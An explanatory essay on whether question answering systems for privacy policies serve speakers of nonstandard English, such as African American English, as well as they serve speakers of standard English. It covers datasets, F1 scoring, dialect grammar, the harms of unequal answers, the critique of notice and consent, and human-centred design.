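# Fairness across language groups in question answering systems: equal access to privacy information and how it is measured

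## Privacy policies, question answering and language varieties

A question answering system takes a question in ordinary language, often together with a document, and returns an answer or the passage that contains it. People can use such a system to ask about privacy policies, the documents in which companies disclose how they gather, use, share and manage personal data. Many of them don't speak the standard English used in schools and newspapers, and they ask their questions in the English they speak. Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, tested three language models and found that they often answered less accurately when the same question was in a nonstandard form of English, such as African American English or Jamaican English. Fairness across language groups here means that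 answers should be equally good whichever form of English a person uses.

Privacy policies have legal effect through a principle known as notice and choice, under which a company posts its policy and users read it, then use the product only if they find the terms acceptable. Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) explain in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* that the United States and the European Union both accept this framework, and that its legitimacy depends on people reading and understanding the policies. Few people do. The policies in their dataset averaged about 3,200 words, while the text relevant to any one question was about 140 words. A question answering system that finds the relevant text can save users much of the work of learning what they need to know to protect themselves.

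Some question answering systems for privacy policies return a whole segment of the policy, while others return a list of sentences or a phrase of a dozen words. A current language model can also write a short reply from policy text that the designer puts in its prompt. To test any of these systems, researchers need questions with known correct answers, and two English-language datasets recur in this work.

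### PrivacyQA and PolicyQA

Ravichander and colleagues built PrivacyQA from the policies of 35 mobile apps in the Google Play Store, with install counts both above and below five million. They wanted questions from the general public, so they hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw an app's name, description and screenshots, but not its privacy policy, and typed five questions for an imaginary privacy assistant. The workers wrote 1,750 questions, mostly short and informal, such as "can i control who sees my data?" Seven experts with legal training then marked the sentences in each policy that answered each question.

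The questions often had no answer in the policy. The experts sorted through 573 of these unanswerable questions. Some had nothing to do with privacy ("will the app consume much space?"), and others were reasonable questions that the policy didn't address. In a sample of 100 test questions, the experts disagreed about the answer to 26.

Klisura and colleagues use PrivacyQA as a classification task, in which the model receives a question and one sentence from a privacy policy and labels the sentence "correct" or "incorrect" as an answer. For the question "Will my data be sold to advertisers?", the sentence "We do not sell your personal information" would count as correct.

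The second dataset, PolicyQA, covers 115 website policies and requires a short span of text as the answer. Ahmad, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *PolicyQA*, argued that a long extract still leaves the user searching, and the correct answers in their dataset average 13.5 words. They started from OPP-115, an existing collection in which skilled annotators had highlighted passages and labelled each with a data practice (for example, collection by the company itself), an attribute of that practice and a value for that attribute. Two expert annotators then wrote questions to fit these labels and the highlighted text, such as "Will you use my contact information?" for a passage that listed "name, address, telephone number, email address". Because one question can fit similar passages in many policies, 714 questions produced 25,017 question-answer pairs.

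PolicyQA is therefore much larger than PrivacyQA by one count and smaller by another, and its questions are more uniform. *Privacy Policy Question Answering Assistant* (2021), which studies a system that summarises policies in response to questions, left PolicyQA out of its evaluation on the grounds that the questions do not fully reflect what real users would ask. The two sets also differ in subject. Data security accounts for 10.5% of the questions in PrivacyQA but only 2.2% of the examples in PolicyQA, which suggests that the public worries about security breaches much more than policies discuss them.

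Who wrote the questions matters in a study of language groups. Ravichander and colleagues selected their workers by location and standing on the platform, and two people wrote the questions in PolicyQA. Neither team recruited question writers by the variety of English they speak. Anyone testing how a system handles African American English therefore has to obtain questions in that variety some other way, and the method affects what the results mean.

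### The F1 score

Researchers score systems on both datasets with F1, a number from 0 to 1 (some papers multiply it by 100) that combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the items a system returned that are right. Recall is the share of the right items that the system returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A system that returns everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 is also poor.

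Klisura and colleagues compute F1 on PrivacyQA over class labels. Suppose a question comes with ten candidate sentences, four of which answer it. A system labels five sentences "correct", and three of them are. Its precision is 3/5, or 0.60, its recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67. A second system labels all ten sentences "incorrect". Six of its labels are right, but it finds no answers, so its F1 for the label "correct" is zero. This is why F1 is preferable to a plain count of right labels when most of a policy is irrelevant to the question. F1 can also be computed for the label "incorrect" (0.73 for the first system) and averaged with the F1 for "correct", which gives 0.70. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version of F1.

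The original PrivacyQA scores aren't comparable with the 2025 scores of Klisura and colleagues, which come from the labelling version of the task. Ravichander and colleagues compared the set of sentences a system picked with the set each expert picked, and used the closest match as the system's score. The best system of 2019, built on the language model BERT, scored 39.8 out of 100, while the experts scored 68.9 against one another. A program that declined every question still scored 28.0, because declining was often right.

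In PolicyQA the items are tokens, here meaning words. In one example, from an Amazon policy, the question is "Is my information shared with others?" and the ten-word reference answer is "we do not give that business your name and address". If a system returns "do not give that business your name", all seven of its words appear in the reference, so precision is 1. It recovers seven of the ten reference words, so recall is 0.7, and F1 is 0.82. The score for the dataset is the average F1 over all questions.

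Partial credit of this kind is sensible for spans, since two careful readers may well start or end a phrase at different points. In the tests by Ahmad and colleagues, the best model scored 56.6 out of 100 on F1 but matched the reference exactly only 29.5% of the time. However, token F1 measures overlap in wording rather than meaning, so a wrong answer can also score highly. If the system instead returned "give that business your name and address", the answer would also have seven words, all of them in the reference, and would earn the same 0.82, though it tells the user the opposite of the truth.

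### Varieties of English

A language variety, or dialect, is a form of a language with its own regular grammar and vocabulary, shared by the people of a region or social group. Standard American English (SAE) is one such variety. American schools teach it and most test sets use it, so researchers tend to take it as the reference point. Another is African American English (AAE), which some authors call African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Millions of people in the United States speak it, but Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) point out in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all its speakers are African American.

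The linguist Pullum argues in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* that AAE follows rules that a speaker can break, whereas mistakes would be haphazard. He is responding to the view, held by many speakers of standard English, that AAE is their own language with mistakes in it.

The best-known case is the zero copula, the absence of a form of "be" where SAE requires one. Green's *African American English / Predicative noun phrases* lists "She a teacher" beside "She is a teacher", both grammatical in AAE. But speakers keep the verb in the past tense ("I was cool"), in the first person singular ("I'm all right"), and wherever it carries stress, which includes the end of a phrase ("what color he is"). Pullum notes that Russian, Arabic and Hungarian also omit the copula under broadly similar conditions.

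AAE also has a habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly. "He be singin'" means that he usually sings, not merely that he is singing now. An example in APiCS Online's *African American English / Uses of the habitual marker* contains both features: "She be telling people she eight" means that she generally tells people that she is eight years old. SAE can express a habit with its simple present ("he sings in a choir"), but it has no present-tense form used only for habits. Outsiders easily misuse this "be". Pullum gives the example of a 1996 *Washington Post* columnist, himself African American, who wrote a comic dialogue in what he took to be AAE and repeatedly used "be" to mean "right now", which is ungrammatical in AAE.

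A third feature is negative concord, in which negative marking spreads through the clause. "I ain't never seen nothin' like it" contains three negative words but has one negative meaning. Critics call this illogical on the principle that two negatives make a positive, but Pullum observes that three negatives would then make a negative, which is what this sentence means. Standard Italian also uses negative concord. "Non ha telefonato nessuno", literally "not has telephoned no one", is the correct way to say that nobody called.

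AAE also forms questions differently. Speakers may leave out the auxiliary verb or leave it after the subject, as in "He in your group?" and "What they was doing?", two examples from APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE. These questions contain fewer of the cues that a program trained only on SAE would use to recognize a question. The habitual "be" can also change which answer is right, because an app may regularly record a user's location without recording it now. Speakers also switch between varieties, so the same person may ask a system a question in either form. Pullum describes two shop assistants who chat in AAE and switch to something close to SAE when a white customer walks in.

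### Unequal accuracy as a harm

One line of research on fairness in the 2010s dealt with programs that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or where to send the police. Blodgett and O'Connor added that software for analysing language may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and they treated that difference as a fairness problem in itself.

Their test case was language identification, in which a program decides whether a message is in English. They drew 20,000 tweets from 2013, half with wording typical of African American neighbourhoods and half with wording typical of white ones, according to a statistical model built on census data. Nearly all of the tweets were in English. They tested four widely used identifiers: the open-source tool langid.py, online services from IBM and Microsoft, which they queried in May 2017, and Twitter's own, whose labels had been stored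 with the tweets in 2013. Comparing tweets of similar length, they subtracted each identifier's accuracy on the African American half from its accuracy on the white half. For tweets of five words or fewer, the gap was 2.8 percentage points with langid.py, 6.6 with Microsoft's service, 15.1 with IBM's and 19.7 with Twitter's. In longer tweets, the gap with langid.py was wider, at 7.0 points for those of six to ten words and 3.6 for the longest. With the three companies' identifiers it shrank to four points or less, and Twitter's did slightly better on the African American half among the longest tweets. But short tweets made up 41.7% of all the African American messages in the collection. An analyst who surveyed opinion from short tweets that Twitter had labelled English would have undercounted African American views by 27% relative to white ones.

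Unequal performance across language groups in question answering is chiefly a *quality-of-service harm*, which arises when a system works less well for one group than for another. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, separates this harm from two older categories. Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of goods such as jobs, housing and credit. Representational harm includes demeaning portrayal, as when searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest". The review divides quality-of-service harm into the alienation people feel when a system fails them, the loss of the service itself, and the extra labour of making it work. One user of voice technology described the labour: "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response."

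The boundaries between the categories are not settled. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) classifies differences in system performance as representational harm. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to Fairlearn, a software package for measuring such differences, counts withholding information as an allocation harm. By that definition, a person who asks whether an app sells her data and gets a useless answer has arguably suffered both kinds, since the service was poor and she did not get the information.

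An F1 score measures only how well the system performed. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on designing tests of language models, uses the term "capability fairness" for performance that is equal, or justifiably different, across groups. It notes that tests of capability fairness are easier to build than studies of real-world outcomes, and that one might expect gaps in performance to lead to harm later. That expectation is reasonable, but showing that a worse answer left someone's data less safe would require a study that followed people after they had read the answer.

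## The argument for equal access to information about data practices

Klisura and colleagues argue that groups who can't ask useful questions about their data are at risk. They draw on a statement by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, that data collection and privacy abuses do disproportionate harm to marginalised communities. In full, the argument runs as follows:

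1. Data practices, meaning what organisations do with personal data, can harm people.
2. People who know about these practices can protect themselves better.
3. Privacy policies, which disclose the practices, are too long and difficult for most people to read.
4. Question answering systems give people the information without the reading.
5. These systems work less well for speakers of some language varieties.
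6. Speakers of those varieties often face the greatest harm from data practices.
7. Therefore, designers should aim for equal quality across language varieties.

The six premises are factual claims, so the conclusion about what designers ought to do also requires the value judgement that the protection a person gets from a system shouldn't depend on the variety of English she speaks. That judgement is easy to accept, so the argument depends mostly on whether the premises are true. On premise 5, Klisura and colleagues measured gaps between varieties in three language models, though on PrivacyQA one model's gap was much smaller than the others'.

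### Harm from data practices

Commercial data practices can harm people. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, lists identity theft, discrimination by retailers and threats to personal safety among the results. It adds that a bank may deny someone a loan because of data on how she pays her bills. EPIC's *Privacy & Racial Justice*, the statement that Klisura and colleagues quote, describes online platforms that use consumer data to deny people of colour housing and jobs. It also describes advertising algorithms that can keep some racial groups from seeing housing and job advertisements.

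Premise 6 goes further because it compares groups. The best-supported comparison in EPIC's statement comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested American face recognition software and found more false matches for Black, Native American and Asian faces. EPIC links such errors to the wrongful arrest of Black men. However, a privacy policy would not have helped these men, since police can scan people's faces without showing them one. The equal-access argument depends on harms that people could have avoided by learning what a policy says, such as an app passing on their location. EPIC gives examples of such harms but doesn't compare how often different groups suffer them. A survey could make that comparison if it also asked people which variety of English they speak.

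EPIC's claim is about race, which is an imperfect guide to the variety of English a person speaks. Klisura and colleagues also tested Welsh English and the dialect of Southwest England. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored lowest on PrivacyQA for the Southwest England dialect, yet nothing in EPIC's statement suggests that people there face unusual harm from data practices. Premise 6 is plausible for speakers of AAE, but it doesn't hold for every group that a system serves badly.

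### The length and difficulty of privacy policies

The evidence that people can't keep up with privacy policies is much stronger. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, gives average policy lengths from four studies, ranging from 1,522 to 3,057 words, and reports that policies have grown substantially over time. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor estimated how long a person would need to read every policy she met online in a year. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, reports their estimate as 244 hours, while Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2024), in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, report it as 201. Even the lower figure is more than half an hour a day, and Susser notes that the estimate covers only reading the words, not understanding them.

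Many people would not understand privacy policies. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of research, reports that policies require at least a college-level reading ability, whereas the average American adult reads at a seventh-grade level (about age 12). Researchers calculate these levels with formulas based on features like word and sentence length, so the levels are only a rough guide to what a person will understand. But the legal experts who worked on PrivacyQA also disagreed about many answers, which suggests that the policies really are hard to understand.

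*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a privacy policy ensures that a company keeps its information about users confidential. People who believe this have little reason to open the policy or ask a system about it, so question answering alone won't reach everyone who would benefit.

### What the law requires

Legislators have tried to improve the documents themselves. Article 12 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires organisations to inform people in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language. Under the EU's guidelines on transparency, "easily accessible" means people should not have to seek the information out.

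American rules vary by state. Virginia requires notices to be "reasonably accessible, clear, and meaningful", and California requires websites to post their policies conspicuously. California's privacy regulations also require a business to offer its notices in the languages in which it ordinarily provides contracts and other information to consumers in the state.

So far, these duties have done little to improve readability. Solove cites a study that compared policies from before and after the GDPR took effect and found "scant" improvement. *A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization* (2026) summarises research over longer periods, in which policies grew in length and became less readable and often more ambiguous.

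None of these provisions mentions dialect, and they would be hard to extend to it. California's rule requires a company that does business in Spanish to post a Spanish notice, but it doesn't require a notice in AAE from a company that never writes contracts in AAE. The plain-language duties govern the text a company writes, so they don't help an AAE speaker who gets a poor answer because a program misinterpreted her question. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, consent requests should be easy for the "average person" to understand, but a request can meet that standard even if a minority struggles with it.

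Leschanowsky, Salamatjoo and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Generated Privacy Q&A Dataset for Conversational AI and User Study Insights*, argue from the EU guidelines that a voice assistant should answer privacy questions asked in natural language. If that is right, an assistant that works well only with standard English is arguably less accessible to people who don't use it. This is an inference from the guidelines, which do not state it explicitly.

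### Evidence that question answering helps

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from Sun and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They built an agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When a user supplies the web address of a privacy policy, the agent fetches the text, splits it into sections, sorts these into ten categories of data practice, summarises them and looks for ways to opt out. The user can then ask it questions. When the researchers gave it the policy of IMDb, a film database, it reported 11 paragraphs about sharing data with third parties and 17 ways to opt out.

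The researchers recruited 100 people aged 18 to 65 through social platforms and personal networks, then randomly assigned half to read a privacy policy and half to use the agent. Everyone then answered three multiple-choice questions, about the data the company collects, how it shares them and what rights users have. People who used the agent averaged 2.6 correct answers, compared with 1.8 for those who read the policy. They also finished in 5.5 minutes rather than 15.8, and rated the task's difficulty at 3.2 out of 10 rather than 7.8.

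The comprehension result deserves the most weight, although the test was short, with only three questions. Sun and colleagues report a difference of 1.24 standard deviations, which agrees with the averages and spreads they give for the two groups. Some of their other effect sizes don't match the averages and spreads. For time, they report a difference of 2.32 standard deviations, but their figures imply about 4.7.

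A more important limit is that the agent gives a summary before the user asks anything, so the study can't separate the benefit of question answering from that of the summary. This matters for language groups because the quality of a summary doesn't depend on how the user phrases a question. Sun and colleagues also tested the model on PolicyQA, where it tended to invent text even though they instructed it to use only words from the policy. The stronger models now available may do this less.

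Leschanowsky and colleagues studied what a good answer looks like. They asked 11 people to imagine that a voice assistant called Silvia had revealed an unsettling knowledge of their family, and to write questions that would show how much it knew. This produced 264 questions. The researchers added others from PrivacyQA and PolicyQA to make 400, and then narrowed these down to 42. For each one they collected three kinds of answer:

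- the reply of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa;
- an excerpt from Amazon's European privacy policy or its help pages;
- new answers, which two researchers drafted from the excerpts and which a privacy technologist, three conversation designers and a legal expert then reviewed.

In January 2023, Alexa answered only four of the 42 questions correctly and gave no response to five. It replied to most of the others with an excuse ("Sorry, I don't know that.") or something equally unhelpful, and the researchers saw no drastic change when they checked again two years later. The excerpts had a median reading grade of 11.3, on a scale that estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs. The two versions of the experts' answers had medians of 8.4 and 8.0.

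Four people then judged answers to five of the questions, picking the best and the worst of three answers at a time. They picked the second version of the experts' answers as the best in quality in 53% of the trials in which it appeared, which, given the design, is eight out of 15. All four judges had expertise in linguistics, and the researchers had recruited them internally. The ratings suggest that experts can write answers that are readable and legally careful, but they don't show that ordinary users would understand more, or that a program could write such answers unaided.

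*You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) is the best source on the errors of a working system. It describes a browser extension that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate a website's privacy policy and chat with users about it. The researchers tested the extension with 22 people in two German cities who rarely or never read privacy policies. All 22 felt that its simpler language helped them understand. The researchers found problems in 60 of the chat's 368 answers. Twelve answers ignored or left out relevant information, another 12 repeated the policy's reassuring marketing language, and five contained made-up information. One of those five recommended a service with worse privacy.

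The chat handled typing errors and several languages, which is encouraging for people who write in a nonstandard variety. But Freiberger and colleagues warn that such tools may favour highly literate people, because working out what to ask is difficult.

None of these three studies compared speakers of different varieties. Sun and colleagues report the age, sex, education and digital skills of their participants, 80% of whom had a university degree, but not which variety they speak. Their result supports the claim that an assistant helps people on average, but it doesn't show how much understanding a speaker of AAE loses when the answers she gets are less accurate.

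### The critique of notice and consent

The main objection to premise 2 is that even if a system answered every question perfectly, a user might still be unable to do anything with the answers. Solove, a law professor, argues that most consent to data practices is a fiction. American law usually treats people as having consented if they keep using a service or fail to opt out. The GDPR requires an affirmative act, such as ticking a box, but this leads to so many requests that people soon stop considering them. In both cases, companies gain legal permission even though hardly anyone has really made a decision.

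Part of the problem is that users can't bargain over a privacy policy, only accept it or go without the service. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom both Solove and Susser quote, argues that staying out of social, commercial and financial life is so burdensome that the choice is hardly free. Switching to a competitor doesn't usually help either. Rothchild, in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, observes that privacy policies differ very little between providers. Terms can also change after the user has agreed to them. Solove cites an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally.

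This lack of options may most affect the people whom premise 6 describes. The National Press Foundation's *Black, LGBT, Disabled People Face AI and Algorithmic Bias, Privacy Advocates Say* quotes one advocate, Shetty, who says that marginalised communities can't put privacy first when doing so would mean losing the benefits of a technology. If so, the people with the most to fear from data practices may be the least able to act on what they learn, which creates a tension within the argument.

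People also need information that no privacy policy contains. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years, and he writes that he still can't say with confidence whether he should use a smart doorbell. To judge the risk, he would have to question a company's engineers, read its contracts with other firms and inspect its security. He would learn from the policy only that security is "reasonable" and that partners are "trusted". A question answering system that works from the policy can't supply the missing details. Data that is harmless alone can also reveal a great deal in combination, and nobody can foresee all the combinations when they consent.

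Solove also doubts that clearer information changes much. He cites an experiment in which Omri Ben-Shahar and his team showed people privacy notices of varying simplicity. Simplifying the notices had essentially no effect on how well people understood them, what they were willing to disclose, or what they expected of their privacy rights. Solove concludes that notices present a dilemma, because short ones leave out important information and long ones overwhelm readers.

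Question answering partly resolves this dilemma. The policy can stay as long as it needs to be, while the user sees only the passage relevant to her question. The improved comprehension in the study by Sun and colleagues suggests that interactive help can succeed where simpler notices failed, though the two experiments used different tests. Such help may also affect decisions. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) reports that people who used a language-model assistant were more likely to avoid consenting to practices that conflicted with preferences they had stated beforehand. Still, turning down a service in an experiment is presumably easier than giving up one that friends or an employer expect you to use.

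Better information could even make matters worse. Corren argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that consent moves the work of gathering information, and eventually the liability for bad results, from companies to individuals. A company with a good question answering system could say that harmed users should have asked it about the company's data practices.

Critics therefore tend to prefer rules that bind companies regardless of what their users know. Solove proposes, among other things, a duty of loyalty to users and a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. EPIC likewise holds that individual rights aren't enough to protect privacy without measures such as limits on data collection. Such rules have a particular advantage for language groups, because they would protect a speaker of Jamaican English whether or not any system understood her questions.

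### The value of information without consent

Susser accepts nearly all of this criticism but still thinks notice is worth having. He argues that critics have treated notice only as a means to consent. Informed consent requires a very high level of understanding, because the person gives up rights and takes responsibility for the outcome. People can do many other useful things with a much rougher understanding.

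He describes three direct benefits. The first is awareness. A person who learns that her cloud storage service sends files to third parties may want to know which files and why, and she can press the company or find an expert to help. The second is self-protection outside the law. She can withhold information, use privacy software or feed a service misleading data, but only if she knows roughly what it collects. Political activists, for example, may want more protection than any regulation will give them. The third is that notice can alert people to other rights. If an automated system ends someone's welfare benefits, she can't contest the decision properly unless she knows that it was made and why.

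Susser also lists indirect benefits. Advocacy groups can read policies on behalf of the public, and a company that has to write a policy may discover practices that it then decides to change. After a 1999 US law required financial institutions to send customers privacy notices, many of them examined how they shared data, often for the first time, and many found practices that they decided to change. These benefits support the duty to publish policies, but the argument for equal access has to rest on the direct benefits, because the indirect ones reach people through lawyers and compliance departments regardless of how well a system understands a user's dialect.

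Those benefits are real, if modest. An accurate answer can lead someone to switch off location sharing or leave a field blank, and neither requires the company's agreement. Susser sees notice as an addition to firm legal limits on data practices, not a replacement, and he admits that reviving notice could give companies moral cover.

Wrong answers are a further reason for equal quality, even for someone who doubts that privacy notices give people much control. A person who is wrongly told that an app keeps her location private may switch on tracking she would otherwise have refused, whereas with no answer she might have stayed cautious. People seem inclined to believe what they are told. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the agent's users rated their trust in the information at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who read the policy itself. If a system makes more mistakes with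 questions in AAE, its speakers will more often act on false reassurance.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument depends mainly on three claims: that knowledge helps people protect themselves, that question answering systems supply this knowledge, and that they supply less of it to some groups. If either of the first two were false, unequal answers would do little to reduce anyone's protection, and if the third were false, there would be no inequality to correct. The first claim is the most contested, but the argument requires only a weak version of it, that some people can sometimes act on what they learn.

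Equal access is more pressing because privacy policies are difficult to read, so a user who gets a poor answer can't easily turn to the policy itself. A speaker of the Southwest England dialect has a claim to good answers even if data practices threaten her no more than anyone else, so the argument doesn't depend on badly served groups also suffering the greatest harm. Where they do, there is a case for going beyond equality and having designers attend to those groups first. The argument leaves open whether "equal" should mean a small gap between groups or a high minimum for all of them.

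The argument for equal access is stronger for information about public benefits than for information about privacy. A person who learns that she qualifies for a payment can apply for it, and a person who learns of a deadline can meet it, so there is much less reason to doubt that knowledge gives people control. Much health information is just as directly useful, but mistakes can be more dangerous. Someone who misjudges a dose because of a wrong answer may come to harm within hours. Answers that were equally unreliable for every group would be unacceptable here, so designers would need to set a minimum standard of accuracy as well as aim for equality. They would also need new evidence, since tests on privacy policies don't measure how well a system explains benefit rules or medicines to someone who asks in African American English (AAE).

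## What human-centred design requires

Klisura and colleagues defend their system by arguing for equal access. They also write that it mirrors human-centred design, which builds systems around their users' needs and involves those users in the work. They cite "Human-centered design", a chapter by the Irish engineer Mike Cooley, and date it to 2000, though it had already appeared in Jacobson's *Information design* (1999).

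Universal Principles of Interior Design's *Human-Centered Design* credits Cooley with the idea of human-centred design and gives its original aim as protecting and extending workers' skills, in both manual and office jobs, where technology tends to erode them. An encyclopaedia article, *Human-centered design*, describes such systems as a partnership in which the person makes the subjective judgements and the machine handles whatever can be quantified. A privacy assistant on this model would find the relevant passage and leave the user to judge whether she accepts the practice. It would also let her use her own variety of English, which is one of her skills, instead of making her rephrase every question.

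### The international standard

ISO 9241-210, an international standard, turns human-centred design into activities that an organisation can plan and check. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023) reproduces the 2019 edition without changes. It lists six principles:

- designers base their work on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments;
- users take part throughout design and development;
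- evaluation from the users' perspective drives and refines the design;
- the process is iterative;
- the design covers the whole user experience;
- the team combines several disciplines and perspectives.

Users can help design the system, supply information or evaluate proposals. In each case they should be actively involved, and the participants should reflect the range of people who will use the product. For consumer products, whose users are scattered, "appropriate representatives" may take part instead.

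ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Designers *shall* identify the relevant groups of users and evaluate the design from the users' perspective, but they *should* involve users. They may also use simulations when testing with users isn't practical or affordable at a particular stage. A team could therefore follow the standard while doing some of its work without users, but hardly all of it. The standard treats feedback from users as a critical source of information and recommends user-centred evaluation before final acceptance of a product.

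To follow these principles, the designers of a privacy assistant would ask speakers of AAE and other varieties what they want to know about their data and how they would ask for it. The speakers would then try a prototype on a real task, such as finding out whether an app shares their location, and the designers would revise the prototype and test it again. Such a test could reveal problems that an F1 score misses, such as people not believing a correct answer.

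### Sharing the decisions

Participatory design and design justice both hold that the people affected by a technology should share in decisions about it. This goes further than the ISO standard, which a company can follow by interviewing people, testing with them and then deciding alone. Participatory design grew out of Scandinavian projects of the 1970s, in which researchers and trade unions tried to give employees a say over the computer systems entering their workplaces. Design justice, a more recent movement, extends this demand to communities harmed by technology and is also concerned with who makes the decisions and who benefits from them.

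The difference matters when a design has a drawback that only the affected group can weigh. Klisura and colleagues' system translates each question into standard English before answering it, which they acknowledge may reinforce dominant norms at the expense of the dialect. Designers who followed the design standard would ask AAE speakers how they felt about the translation. In a participatory project, AAE speakers could reject it and insist on a model that handles questions as they wrote them, even if it took longer to build.

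However, it is hard to say who could make such a decision for AAE speakers. They have no elected body, and they disagree about how software should word its answers to them. Participatory design worked most easily in a single workplace, where a union could speak for the staff. A privacy assistant for the general public would need another way to choose representatives. A panel of a dozen volunteers might have little more claim to speak for the group than the designers do.

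### Who took part in the privacy project

Klisura and colleagues call their system human-centred partly because it adds information about the user's dialect to the model's prompt. *Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, a poster from the same project by Bernaga, Klisura and colleagues, describes human-centred design more explicitly, as experts working with community representatives. Their expert is a language model with instructions about privacy policies, and their community representative is a language model with instructions about a dialect.

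Neither account mentions interviews, user tests, or any involvement of dialect speakers, such as reviewing the dialect descriptions. A rule-based program turned the standard English questions into dialect. The researchers themselves checked more than 500 of the system's translations back into standard English and found no invented content.

Such a review might well have changed the system. The prompt describes Jamaican English under the heading "Jamaican English (Jamaican Patois)", although linguists generally treat Patois as a creole distinct from Jamaican English. The description of Indian English begins with pronunciation, which is little help with a typed question. The poster gives "might will y'all sell my informations?" as the AAE version of "will you sell my information?", and an AAE speaker could have said whether anyone would ask that. The dialect descriptions raised the average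 F1 of the system's first answers on PrivacyQA from 0.521 to 0.577, but they made a difference of less than 0.01 once the system had reviewed those answers.

The researchers therefore did part of what the standard requires. They identified groups that existing systems serve badly and measured how a change affected each one. But they didn't involve those groups, and their own inspection is a weak substitute. The standard allows inspection by experts but states that it is less reliable the more the inspectors differ from the real users.

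In their defence, Klisura and colleagues point out that large amounts of training data may be difficult to collect from these communities, particularly in sensitive fields. Their method needs only a short description of each dialect, and they tested it on 50. A team that had to recruit speakers of all 50 before writing any code might never start. It also makes little sense to take up people's time with a prototype that can't yet handle simple questions.

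This is a good defence of building a first version without users, but a weaker defence of evaluating it without them, because a test needs far fewer people than a training set does. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) reports a two-week online survey in which 76 speakers of Bavarian rated dialect text. Recruiting speakers of Aboriginal English might be harder, but a project on 50 dialects could at least have started with speakers of one or two of them.

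### Language models as stand-ins for speakers

A dialect model can legitimately be used in a finished system, since no company could have a Jamaican reviewer check every question while the user waits. But it cannot represent a community during design, because a list of grammatical features contains nothing about what speakers want to know, what they would find insulting or which compromises they would accept.

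Models don't always reproduce even the language convincingly. When the Bavarian speakers rated text written by an AI model, those from Upper Bavaria rated it more highly than those from Lower Bavaria. A designer who consulted only Upper Bavarians would have overestimated how highly Bavarian speakers overall rated the text, and consulting only the model would not have revealed the regional difference.

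A model can also seem more typical of a group than its members do. In one experiment, 228 Black American annotators read extracts from interviews and tweets, each followed by either the speaker's real words or a language model's continuation, which they rated on a scale from −2 to 2. For the interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE), GPT's continuations scored 1.18 for containing AAE features, while the real ones scored 0.18. GPT's also scored higher for sounding like something a Black American would say (1.01 against 0.39). This may be because the model packed in recognisable features, while real speakers move between AAE and mainstream English. The annotators mostly didn't find the models' AAE mocking, but they leaned slightly towards finding it so in the tweets continued by Llama, Meta's model.

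These results concern imitation, which is easier than representing what people want. A model could write flawless AAE and still be a poor guide to whether AAE speakers want a chatbot to use it.

### Being understood and being answered in dialect

Even researchers who belong to a group can misjudge what its members want. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), many of whom speak African American English (AAE), Queer slang or both, predicted in *Not Like Us, Hunty* that people would trust and rely on a language model more if it used their own variety. In the study, 498 AAE speakers watched short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated model suggested an answer to each question, and participants could accept it or work out their own. Each participant used one model that wrote in AAE and another that wrote in Standard American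 English (SAE).

The African American English speakers relied more on the model that wrote in Standard American English (SAE), trusted it more, found it less frustrating and preferred it overall. A second group, of 487 people who use Queer slang, also relied more on the SAE model. But they had no significant preference between the two models and felt more connected to the one that used their slang. Designers therefore can't safely assume that results from one community apply to another.

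Participants in this experiment read suggestions in African American English (AAE) but didn't ask questions in it. Someone may want a system to understand their dialect but not to answer in it, and people give different answers when surveyed about the two separately.

Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages in September and October 2023. They asked how useful people would find various tools, most of which didn't yet exist for their dialect:

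| Tool | Understands dialect: in favour | Answers in dialect: in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant, such as Siri or Alexa | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |

With both tools, many more people wanted to be understood in dialect than wanted answers in dialect. Several respondents worried that a system wouldn't reproduce their dialect accurately enough. Respondents were also less keen on tools for writing than on tools for speech. For search engines that accept dialect, 43% were in favour and 43% against, and some commented that they found it easier to write in standard German. The lower interest in writing tools is relevant to privacy assistants, because people mostly use them by typing.

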